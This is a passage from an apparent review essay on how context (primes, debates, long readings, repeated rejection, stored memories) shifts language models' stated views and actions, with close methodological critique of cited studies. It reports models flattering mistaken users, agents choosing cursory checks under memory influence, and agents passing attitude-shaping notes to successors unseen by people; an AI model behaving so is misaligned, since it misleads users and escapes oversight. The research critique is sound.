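The gap between positive and negative essays was 1.76 when the model was ordered to write them and 2.32 when it was offered a choice. About three-quarters of the larger gap was present without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may come simply from having a slanted text in the context. They argue that the remaining quarter needs a different explanation, since a text should have the same influence whether or not the model chose to write it. They call this effect of choice a functional analogue of human selfhood. Differences in persuasiveness, at least as rated by Claude 3.5, don't explain the effect, which remained after controlling for those ratings.

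However, the two prompts differed in wording as well as in the freedom they gave the model. One was an order, and the other was a polite request with a reason, so any of those words could have affected the rating that followed. To test the effect of choice itself, a study would need to try several wordings of both the order and the request and find the effect across all of them.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study with a new condition in which the user supplied the essay. GPT-4o's ratings still followed the essay's slant. They also did so when the whole exchange was put into a single message, whether the essay was labelled as the user's or the model's. GPT-4o therefore didn't have to write the essay, or see it labelled as its own, to be influenced by it.

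This is a strong objection to explaining the basic shift by dissonance. It doesn't settle the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the study that didn't test that effect. They argue more broadly that every effect of a prompt works through the context, so pointing to the context is not an alternative to a psychological explanation. That is true, but it applies equally to any other account of why one text has more influence than another. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge that they treated the model as a person. They had claimed only that it mimics human dissonance, and they say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

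### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation for self-repetition is that a model continues whatever pattern is already in the conversation, whether a word, a letter or a type of reply, as in the copying rule used earlier to explain the Gallup results. If this explanation is right, one "no" should make another more likely even when the topic changes. The evidence for that is weak. When the questions were shuffled, refusals were only 4 to 9 points more likely after another refusal, and Temkit's runs of "no" had the opposite effect.

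Temkit tried to test whether models copy earlier words or follow earlier verdicts by asking "Should this code be rejected?", so that "yes" meant a bad review. A model that copies words should respond to a run of "yes" answers as it did before, while one that follows verdicts should respond as it previously did to a run of "no" answers. The differences between the two versions of the question were too small to support a conclusion, given only 21 items and two models.

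Another explanation is that the model produces answers that are consistent with each other. If so, earlier answers should affect related questions more than unrelated ones, as *Old Habits Die Hard* found. This explanation also fits the moral stories, where the model kept a verdict more often when it came with a rationale. But the reasons themselves may matter less than they appear to, because when a user disagreed with the verdict, filler that only claimed careful thought had much of the effect of a real rationale of the same length.

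If this consistency depended on a sense of authorship, a model's own essay should affect the model more than someone else's does. Cummins and colleagues found an effect in both cases, so authorship isn't necessary. It could still add to the effect, but only comparing the two effect sizes would show whether it does.

A tendency to vary answers explains GPT-4o's random digits, which the copying and consistency accounts would not predict. This tendency probably applies when the question calls for variety, or when repetition suggests that the user wants something new. Comparison with earlier items can make a second "no" less likely even without this tendency, because the earlier items change what counts as bad.

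A single experiment could distinguish most of these accounts. It would plant both "yes" and "no" on good items and on bad ones, attribute the verdicts to the model in half the conversations and to the user in the other half, and word the final question so that "yes" is favorable in one version and unfavorable in the other. If the model is copying, its final answer would repeat the planted word. If it is staying consistent, its answer would match the planted verdict, even when that requires the opposite word. If it is comparing items, its answer would depend on the quality of the earlier items, whatever verdict they had received.

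## Unrelated words, topics and moods as primes

In Temkit's experiment, the planted history contained judgments of the same kind that the final question asked for. Other researchers plant unrelated material, such as a stray word, a chat about chess, a distressing story or a picture. If this material changes the values a model states, the change is hard to defend as reasoning, and few users would think to look for the cause.

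To establish priming, a researcher has to show that the meaning of the earlier material changed the answer. As with planted histories, a comparison with a fresh context can't show this by itself. Let $h$ be the prime and $n$ a neutral text of the same length and form. The total effect then has two parts:

$$p(a \mid q, h) - p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \underbrace{[\,p(a \mid q, h) - p(a \mid q, n)\,]}_{\text{meaning}} + \underbrace{[\,p(a \mid q, n) - p(a \mid q, \varnothing)\,]}_{\text{any added text}}.$$

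A study without a neutral prime can measure only the sum.

### Two kinds of priming in people

People recognise the word "doctor" faster after "nurse" than after "cat", a well-established effect that psychologists call semantic priming. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) found it in 19 languages with 25,163 participants, although its size varied by language.

Social priming is the much bolder idea that a subtle cue changes what people think of others or how they act. In the best-known example, people walked more slowly after reading words about old age. In another, people did 13% better on a trivia test after the word "professor" than after "soccer hooligans".

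*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments as closely as possible. Of the 18 attempts whose team included one of the original researchers, 12 found a significant effect in the expected direction. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams did, and their average effect was d = 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03), compared with 0.72 in the original studies. The replications had a median of 126 participants, compared with 57 in the original studies.

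In a classic finding from 1979, people who had worked with hostile phrases judged a man in a short story to be more hostile. This kind of judgment is closer to a survey answer than walking speed is. When many laboratories closely followed the original methods in 2018, the effect was nearly zero.

Some psychologists still defend social priming. A large 2023 meta-analysis of the published literature concluded that the effect is real even after corrections for bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction can be trusted if the published studies are badly skewed. Defenders also argue that the effects depend on subtle conditions that other teams fail to recreate. That could explain a few failed replications, but it would have to explain all 52, which involved more than 160 researchers. The sceptics have the stronger case, at least for the findings that independent teams have tried to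 repeat.

A paper that reports "priming" in a language model may mean either kind, and only semantic priming has a secure human counterpart.

### Single words

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for semantic priming in GPT-3, a model now several generations old. They asked the model whether a sequence of letters could form a word, and measured the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". GPT-3 was almost certain about normally written words, so they put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters to make any priming effect easier to detect. They tested each of 300 target words once after a related word and once after an unrelated one, and introduced the prime in three ways.

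| How the prime appeared | After an unrelated word | After a related word |
|---|---|---|
| in a sentence stating that it is a word | 56–66% | 76–81% |
| as GPT-3's earlier answer to a request for any word | 78–81% | 85% |
| alone, followed by a full stop | 78–79% | 74–78% |

The ranges cover target words of four, five and six letters. Related words helped in the first two versions but not in the third, where they lowered the figure for four-letter words from 79% to 74%. This drop may be due to chance, because the significance tests treat six punctuation variants of each prompt as independent evidence.

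The design is good by the standards of this field, with hundreds of items, several wordings and primes of about equal length, but it lacks a version with no prime. After an unrelated word, GPT-3 was much less confident in the sentence version than when the word stood alone. The related word may therefore have mostly reversed a drop in confidence that the sentence caused, without making the target easier to recognise than with no prime.

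The word pairs came from the Semantic Priming Project, a collection of 768 people's responses to 1,661 target words. *The influence of prime characteristics in semantic priming* points out that related words also tend to occur in the same texts, so it is hard to separate the effects of meaning and of appearing together. Appearing together may explain most of the priming in a model trained to predict words from the words around them.

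### The red shirt and the apple

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by describing a friend who arrives at a fruit market in his favourite bright red shirt and asking whether he is most likely to buy a banana, an apple, a pear or grapes. The models favoured the apple, and the paper counts all six as showing a priming effect.

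The paper does not report how often the models chose the apple when the friend wore a blue shirt or when the puzzle left out his clothes. Apples are a common purchase, so the models might have chosen the apple anyway. Shapley values provide some evidence that the colour mattered. They estimate each word's contribution by adding it to different subsets of the other words and averaging the change in the answer's probability. "Bright red" contributed strongly to "apple". But the calculation uses prompts with words missing, and a model may process a broken sentence differently from a whole one.

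Even if the colour did raise the choice of the apple, the shift need not be priming. People who write puzzles rarely mention a bright red shirt for no reason, and a reader may sensibly take it as a hint at the intended answer. The word "favourite" also suggests that the friend likes red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would pick the apple 40% of the time without the shirt, and that it thinks there is an even chance that the colour is a hint. It should then pick the apple with probability

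$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.70.$$

The shirt has added 30 points by inference alone.

Both explanations predict more banana answers if the shirt is yellow, so changing its colour wouldn't distinguish between them. A better test would remove the reason to treat the colour as a hint, for example by stating that a computer chose the shirt at random, or by mentioning the colour in an earlier task that is clearly finished. If the answers still shifted, priming would be the more likely explanation. The test would also need many more items, because one puzzle about fruit can't show a general tendency.

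### Chess, jokes and gospel music before a values questionnaire

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) placed unrelated material before questionnaires about values. The main questionnaire measures ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. GPT-3.5 answered each item separately, without seeing its other answers, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. The researchers repeated everything with 50 different orders of the answer options.

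In one experiment, the item came at the end of a short chat about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke, with GPT-4 playing the user. In another, it followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre. A third changed only the format, presenting the item as a chat message, a configuration file, LaTeX, or Python or C++ code. Chat topic and format significantly shifted all ten values, and the music paragraphs shifted all except power.

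Kovač and colleagues compare these shifts with changes in people. The largest human change they cite is d = 0.53, for example in how much people valued conformity at age 28 compared with age 20. GPT-3.5's largest shift was 5.86, for power, between the chat and C++ formats. As with the essays about Putin, this comparison is misleading, because the model's runs differed only in the order of the options.

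It is fairer to compare how well the ten values keep their relative positions. The correlation between two profiles is 1 if they match perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.90 between the grammar and poem chats but only 0.40 between the grammar and joke chats. It was at least 0.77 among the music paragraphs, but 0.05 between chat and C++. For people, it averaged 0.59 between the ages of 20 and 28. Some topics and formats therefore changed the profile more than eight years of early adulthood change a person's, while music changed it less.

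The joke and the C++ format both lowered benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and nature) and self-direction, and raised achievement and power. The model's choices may have depended less on the item's content and more on the position of the options. Over 50 shuffled orders, choices based on position average out near the middle of the scale, which would lower any value the model usually rates highly and raise any it usually rates low. This would explain the shifts without the model having taken on a joker's or a programmer's values.

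The music paragraphs are better evidence for an effect of meaning, since all of them are encyclopedia text about music. Tradition scored higher after gospel than after heavy metal (d = 2.89), and stimulation scored higher after heavy metal (d = 1.97). Most people would have guessed these two shifts, although Kovač and colleagues describe the shifts in general as hard to predict. However, each style had only one paragraph, so the effect may come from the particular wording, and the paragraphs were not matched for length.

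A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), used the same five chat topics with 21 models. When the models played no character, the average correlation between a model's profiles after different topics was 0.84 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, 0.47 for the chat version of Llama 2 70B and 0.17 for the version without chat training. GPT-3.5's sensitivity was therefore not typical of every model, even at the time.

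The researchers also had the models play 60 characters from Tolkien's books and checked whether the characters kept their ranking on each value, for example whether Gandalf stayed above Gollum in benevolence. For the best model, the correlation between rankings after different topics was 0.43. Among people, the correlation was 0.57 over two years of childhood and 0.66 over eight years of early adulthood. The models' behaviour in role-play was often unstable too. When the characters decided how many coins to give to beggars, the highest correlation between topics was 0.31, although it reached 0.68 when the models played famous people planning how much time to spend on religious practice.

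The low correlations between topics partly reflect differences between individual chats, because the software generated each chat afresh and even two chats about chess would differ. If rankings after two chess chats correlated at only 0.60, a correlation of 0.43 between chess and grammar would suggest that the change of subject had a modest effect. Comparing rankings after repeated chats on the same topic would provide the missing baseline.

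The length of a prime can also change the results, even if the prime has nothing to do with values. Kovač and colleagues extended the test to 14 opening messages for two of the models and found that the rankings were less stable among the longer messages. For the best model, letting the chat grow from 3 to 43 messages lowered the correlation from 0.42 to about 0.16, as the characters' profiles became more similar.

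These models all date from before 2025, and the closest evidence on newer models is mixed. The extremists' number codes described earlier influenced Claude Opus 4.6 but not Claude Haiku 4.5, and Temkit's factual exchanges hardly changed GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts. Neither experiment used a values questionnaire, so they don't show whether a chat about chess would still change a current model's scores.

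### Distressing and calming text

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) tried to change something like a model's mood. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, they gave GPT-3.5 prompts meant to induce emotions. Those meant to induce anxiety raised its scores on an anxiety questionnaire, changed its choices in a task that involves trying out uncertain options, and strengthened its social biases on a separate test.

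In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 complete a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. The model scored about 31 at first and 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events such as an ambush. When relaxation exercises followed the traumatic account, the score fell to about 44, still above its initial level. The study also used a vacuum-cleaner manual as a control text, which makes it unlikely that the rise came simply from reading something first.

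The questionnaire scores can also be explained without mood. The questionnaires ask how the respondent feels right now, so "tense" is a natural continuation of a vivid ambush story, just as a calm answer is after a calm description of a beach. Changes in an unrelated task, such as choosing between uncertain options, are more informative because the task doesn't ask about feelings. Even there, a frightening story differs from a manual in vocabulary, characters and implied danger as well as emotion. Several neutral stories about people would be a closer match. Therapy-style framing and repetitive work before an attitude survey are even harder to interpret, because they change the model's role or task along with any mood.

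### Pictures before a game of cooperation

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) tested models that accept pictures as well as text. The models played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two cooperators lose $1 each and two defectors lose $3 each. If only one player defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses $5. The prompt described a repeated game, but every recorded choice was a first move.

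The primes were AI-generated pictures, 30 of people being kind and helpful and 30 of people being selfish and aggressive. Each model made 200 choices per picture. The table gives the average defection rate, then the percentage-point gap between the two kinds of picture, first with the ordinary prompt and then with two attempted remedies. Ong tried step-by-step reasoning only on the three open models.

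| Model | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures | Gap | Gap when told to ignore the picture | Gap with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3 | 0.3 | |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4 | 3.2 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 5.0 | 1.2 | |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.6 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 10.1 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.1 | −1.1 | −3.3 |

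Five of the six models defected significantly more often after selfish pictures. Ong notes that the shifts are modest and may not matter in some applications. GPT-4o's gap looks tiny partly because it almost never defected, but it still defected about five times as often after selfish pictures.

Ong also ran each model without a picture, and those results show why a neutral prime matters. Pixtral defected 37% of the time with no picture, and that rate rose by 26 points after kind pictures and 36 points after selfish ones. If Ong had used only selfish pictures, the whole 36-point rise might have been attributed to selfishness, even though most of it also occurred after kind pictures. Qwen defected 40% of the time with no picture, less often after kind pictures, and about as often after selfish ones. Kindness may have made Qwen more cooperative while selfishness had no effect, or any picture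 may have made it more cooperative while selfishness cancelled that effect. Testing a third set of pictures, of people doing something unremarkable such as waiting for a bus, would distinguish between these explanations.

A model might also take the picture as a portrait of its opponent. It would then have a reason to adjust its choices to the picture, since cooperating in a repeated game benefits a player only if the partner reciprocates. Telling the model to ignore the picture should remove that reason, but the instruction clearly reduced the gap only for GPT-4o, while Qwen and Pixtral kept most of theirs. This favours priming as the explanation, though small models may be bad at following such an instruction.

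Step-by-step reasoning nearly closed the gap for Qwen and Pixtral, but it also changed their strategy. Qwen's defection rate rose by more than 20 points after both kinds of picture, a larger change than the pictures had made. The prompt also asked the models to plan ahead and consider what the other player might be thinking, so any of the three instructions could have caused these effects.

In a second experiment, Ong put the table of losses into the picture and coloured it. One version showed mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and the other swapped the colours. Gemini defected in 38% of 1,000 choices when defection was red and in 96% when it was green. The shift was 9 points for Pixtral, 7 for GPT-4o and 5 or 6 for Qwen, and there was no clear effect on the other two models. The two pictures differ only in colour, but Ong tested just one pair. Green and red often mean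 "recommended" and "avoid", so Gemini may have read the colours as advice, much as a model may read the red shirt as a hint.

Ong tried to weaken the colour effect in Pixtral by hiding the parts of the picture that seemed least relevant to the task. The effect shrank steadily once more than 70% of the picture was hidden, but it stayed statistically significant until 90% was hidden, when the model could no longer read the losses.

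## Long conversations, reading and work

Most of the primes in the previous section were short, but an assistant that works for hours also reads other people's arguments, whole documents and complaints about its drafts. Geng and colleagues measured how much such material changes a model's views. They asked a model for its position, gave it a long task, and then repeated the question with the task still in context.

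Two of the tasks tested whether talking to another model would change a model's position. In the first, two models from different companies debated a question they disagreed on. In the second, one model tried for ten rounds to persuade the other with a single technique, such as relevant facts or empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether a city should let street artists perform without all their permits, and 30 safety queries, which are requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse.

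The other two tasks had no persuasive purpose. In the reading task, a model received up to 80,000 words from one of 14 political works, seven conservative and seven progressive, including Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, it searched the web for material about the same works and wrote a report. The questions asked before and after these tasks covered 51 issues in American politics, such as gun control.

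The researchers also measured actions by asking what the model would do in a concrete case or by giving it software tools whose use implied a stance. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, first for stated positions and then for actions.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
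| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | | | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

GPT-5 changed its stated position on more than half of the questions after a debate, and on 61% to 73% after persuasion, depending on the technique. But DeepSeek V3.1 changed its position less often after persuasion with any of the five techniques than after a debate. Some of GPT-5's changes may have been towards refusing the safety queries, because Claude often refused them and tended to convince its partner that they were harmful.

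Reading changed fewer answers than debate did. The paper's abstract reports a 27.2% shift for Grok 4 after it read texts from the opposing side, but that figure is the average over all 14 works. Grok 4 changed 34% of its positions after the conservative works and 20% after the progressive ones.

In the reading task, the models also had to summarise the parts that best captured the spirit of the document. Each model therefore wrote a slanted text before it answered again, much as GPT-4o did when it wrote essays about Putin, so the effect of reading alone may be smaller. With conservative works, the shift generally grew as the model read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while with progressive works any change came mostly early.

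Research had the weakest effect on models' stated positions. Geng and colleagues think this is because research agents collect short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. If so, the effect could be weak because the models had less text in context, and the result doesn't show that they resist material they have chosen themselves.

### What the models said and what they did

The models' actions and stated positions changed by different amounts. After debate, GPT-5's positions changed more than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse. After research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 changed about 10% of their positions but about 24% of their tool choices.

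Over ten rounds of persuasion, GPT-5's and Claude's stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while the shift in their actions kept growing. A researcher who measured only actions and stopped after two rounds would have underestimated the eventual change.

However, the measure of action is rough. In one task, the model processed entry applications at a border checkpoint and denied one from a traveller without the required documents. Another model, acting as judge, counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an official who favoured looser controls might well have made the same decision under the existing rules. The judge also had to classify compromises as either "support" or "oppose". It classified a plan to let the street artists perform under a long list of conditions as "support", but might have chosen "oppose" if the conditions had been slightly stricter.

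### Changes that would have happened anyway

Since replies vary between identical runs, some answers would have changed without any task in between. Suppose a model chooses one of two options with probability $p$ each time. Its two answers then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

When a model answers the same two-option question twice, its answers differ by chance 18% of the time if it chooses its preferred option 90% of the time, and 50% of the time if it has no preference. A study that compares answers before and after a task counts these differences as shifts. A researcher can measure how often they occur by asking the question twice with no task in between, then compare that rate with the rate after the task.

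Geng and colleagues report no such repeat. Their significance tests compare the share of changed answers with zero, and random variation alone can push that share above zero. The choice of questions for the debates may have raised it further. If a model gave an unusual answer by chance, it was more likely to disagree with its partner, so the question was more likely to enter the study. When asked again, the model would tend to return to its usual answer.

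The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a less obvious version of the same problem. The researchers gave a change a positive score if it moved away from the model's original side of the scale. Suppose a model has no view, and its ratings vary around the midpoint of 50 in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Whichever side the first rating falls on, the second will be 50 on average, so the expected score is

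$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\sigma.$$

With a standard deviation of 10, the study would record a shift of 8 points in a model that hadn't changed. This is the worst case, because a model with a firm view rarely gives an answer on the other side of the midpoint by chance.

GPT-5's ratings moved by 29 points after debate. For chance alone to produce that shift, its ratings would need a standard deviation of about 37, which would scatter them across nearly the whole scale, so the shift is probably mostly real. GPT-OSS-120B's ratings moved by 9 to 13 points across debate and persuasion, which chance alone could produce if its ratings had a standard deviation of 11 to 17.

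In the reading task, comparing conservative and progressive works partly controls for random variation. That variation should be similar after both kinds of work, so a difference between them is better evidence of an effect than a change after one kind alone. The table averages the paper's results over the seven works of each kind, with the conservative works first.

| Model | Positions changed | Movement in ratings | Tool choices changed |
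|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15% / 6% | 6 / −1 | 12% / 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27% / 9% | 14 / 2 | 23% / 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% / 11% | 6 / 2 | 30% / 26% |
| Grok 4 | 34% / 20% | 37 / 0 | 48% / 17% |

(These averages don't always match the paper's main results. Grok 4's tool choices changed 33% of the time here, against 23.3% in the first table.)

Grok 4 clearly responded to the conservative works, because its positions, ratings and tool choices all moved. The 20% rate at which it appeared to change sides after the progressive works is much less convincing, because its ratings did not move on average. If it had changed sides on a fifth of the questions, going from 25 to 75 on each, its average rating would have risen by 10 points unless its other ratings had moved further toward its original side. Gemini's tool choices changed at similar rates after every work, between 23% and 33%.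 A model that picked the same tool about 83% of the time would make different choices in two runs about 28% of the time, even without reading anything.

The progressive works are an imperfect control because the models already leaned progressive, which left fewer answers for these works to change. A smaller shift after them therefore doesn't prove that they were less persuasive.

After doing research, GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its positions on the same political questions. Its answers to them therefore can't vary much by chance, so most of its shift after reading is probably real. The debates used other questions, so the 1.7% doesn't show how much of the 54.7% shift there could be due to chance.

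### Work that keeps coming back

Reading and debate expose a model to opinions. Hall, Imas and Nguyen tested whether ordinary work can change a model's stated politics without them, in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026). They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document according to strict rules. The researchers varied four conditions independently:

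- **Work:** the manager either accepted the summary quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds with no explanation beyond the remark that it still did not fully meet the rules.
- **Pay:** the four workers received equal pay, or unequal pay based on performance, on a coin toss or on a preference for a worker operated by a human.
- **Tone:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
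- **Stakes:** the prompt either mentioned no consequences or warned that low performers might be shut down and replaced.

The model then rated political statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeated rejection made it rate the system as less legitimate, and the effect was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejection also raised support for redistribution and labour unions, but the other two models showed no such change. Pay and the manager's treatment of the model made no large difference.

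The researchers compared sessions with repeated rejection to sessions without it. Chance affects both groups equally, so this design handles random variation better than a before-and-after comparison.

Hall and colleagues describe the shifts as only 2% to 5% of the scale, yet the standardised effect size for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached $d = -0.6$, which researchers often call medium to large. A small spread in the scores reconciles the two figures. On a scale from 1 to 7, which is six points long, 5% is 0.3 points. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, then

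$$|d| = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6.$$

The shift of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale is small, but it stands out because sessions with one model vary little, as with the essays about Putin. Averaging several statements into one score reduces the spread further. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a $d$ of only 0.2. The $d$ therefore doesn't show that the model's politics changed much.

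The cause is less certain than the effect, because a session with five or six rejections is also longer than one with quick approval and contains more of the model's own drafts. Adding a group that went through as many revisions but received a clear reason each time would show whether the missing explanations matter. The rejections also ran through most of the conversation, while the model learned about its pay only after the task, so it would be premature to conclude that models care more about work than pay.

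### Notes and memory between sessions

If a long conversation has changed a model's answers, starting a new one works as a remedy as long as the old material is left out. But many agents write notes for later sessions, and those notes are added to the new context.

Hall and colleagues tested this in a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions, which they call preliminary. After the task, each agent wrote two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself that would work in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then received the notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, they still showed the shift in attitudes if their notes came from agents whose work had been repeatedly rejected.

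Deleting the old conversation removed the rejections from the context but left a description of them. The new agent used the same model and had not been through the bad conditions. It had only read a short text about them, so that text acted as a planted history written by another session. A new session may therefore not be a fresh start, and someone has to check what it loads to know. This check is easy to overlook when agents write notes for other agents and no person reads them.

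*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models in everyday chats, such as one about organising a garage, in which the user made a passing remark suggesting unease with something such as numbers or forms. A model wrote memory notes from the chat, and a later session used them to answer a question that required important details. The notes recorded the user's unease in 78% to 100% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% in control chats without the remark. Such a control is useful for any study of notes.

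With these notes, Gemini left out important information 14 percentage points more often than in sessions without the earlier chat. But notes from the same chat without the remark raised the rate from 16% to 27%, so the remark added only about 3 points, a difference that chance could explain. Without this comparison, the whole increase would have looked like a response to the user's unease. For DeepSeek, the remark had a clearer effect, adding 8 points.

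Consumer assistants carry information between chats in a similar way. They usually store short statements about the user and insert them into the system prompt of each new conversation, according to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but according to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), OpenAI does not explain in its help pages how ChatGPT selects that material. A researcher who tests ChatGPT through an ordinary account with memory switched on may therefore not know what is in the context.

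Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, come closest to testing whether a stored profile changes a model's stated politics. They asked 13 models to comment on policy news items, and other models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). A description of the user's political type shifted the stance relative to comments on the same items without any user information, and so did an opinion in the user's message. The models most sensitive to a user's opinion were not necessarily the most sensitive to the user's type. When both were present, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

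These shifts may not be changes in the model's own views. The prompt described the task as providing an analysis for a user with the given background, which could be read as a request to tailor the answer. Agreement with a mistaken user is harder to defend. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages containing claims that a model should correct or at least qualify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points.

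Extra text alone does not explain the rise in agreement. In two controls, a profile of a different person had little effect, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered agreement by 1.5 points. The rise appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When the long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, agreement was still 2.4 points above the rate with no added context.

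*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead of invented profiles. Thirty-eight people chatted with a model for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then gave several models either a person's conversation history or a memory profile based on it, and asked for advice about personal conflicts. With the memory profile, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout responded to the conversations but not to the profiles.

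The participants also rated how well political explanations matched their own views. The match improved only when the model could infer those views, by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. A history full of coding questions may not reveal a user's political views, and so may leave political answers unchanged.

Stored preferences can also change actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of the user's private life. In one example, a user who liked to skim novels needed to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent chose a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. Memories that expressed such a preference shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings in a worse direction. With neutral memories of the same length and style, the figure was 5% to 12%, which covers both random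 variation and the effect of having any memories at all. Subtracting this baseline gives an estimate of the effect of the preferences themselves. Geng and colleagues' figures lack this correction.

Part of the effect came from words shared between the memories and the tasks. When the researchers paired each task with memories written for a different task, so that no key words matched, the effect fell to 85% of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 41% in GPT-5.4.

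The largest percentages in these studies come from tests designed to produce large effects, so they do not describe ordinary use. Dabas and colleagues refined each scenario over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that would make models fail, then found a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models for agreement caused by memory. Such tests show that many models have a weakness. The 7 points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study are a more cautious estimate of the effect's size, though their messages were also designed to invite agreement.

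### Role-play, awareness and good arguments

One objection to the work experiment is that the models were only playing a part. The prompt gave each model a job, a manager and pay, and training text contains many accounts of frustrated workers who want change. A reader commenting on Imas's copy of the report argues that the result is "context-sensitive persona adoption" and not a drift in preferences. Hall and colleagues largely accept this description, but reply that the persona could still matter if the same agent later assessed insurance claims or job applications.

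That reply is reasonable, but the experiment measured only survey answers and short political texts, not decisions of that kind. Geng and colleagues' results show that stated positions don't reliably indicate how much actions change. The role-play explanation could also be tested by removing the story about Worker C. If rejection still had the same effect, the worker persona would be a less likely cause.

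The models may also have realised they were in a study. Hall and colleagues saw clear signs of this in some of the texts, and another reader suggested that a contrived job followed by a political survey might encourage radical answers. Every model took the survey, so awareness alone would not explain the difference between the groups. But it could if five unexplained rejections made the experiment more obvious than quick approval did.

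A third objection, which applies mainly to debate and reading, is that a good argument can justify a change of view, and counting changed answers doesn't measure whether the arguments were good.

In the reading task, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each of ten political topics and measured the shift again. With three conservative works, Grok 4 changed about 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and 83% to 90% when up to 200 of the most relevant sentences were missing. Arguments about the specific policy therefore seem to account for little of the shift. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of the text matters more.

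The paper's method selected sentences by similarity of meaning, so it may have missed arguments that bear on a policy without mentioning it. For example, a general case for small government is a reason to oppose many programmes. The reverse test also fits the framing explanation less well than the paper suggests, because for Grok 4 the 50 most relevant sentences on their own had as much effect as the whole text. Perhaps any sizeable sample of a conservative book conveys its outlook, which the model then applies to questions the book never discusses.

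## The same questions with the conversation kept or cut

A model may describe itself as independent-minded and then refuse to give way when a user disagrees with it. The refusal could reflect a lasting disposition, or the model could be acting on the self-description still in its context. A researcher can tell the two apart by repeating the disagreement in a new conversation without the self-description. If the model now gives way, its earlier refusal depended on the self-description being in its context.

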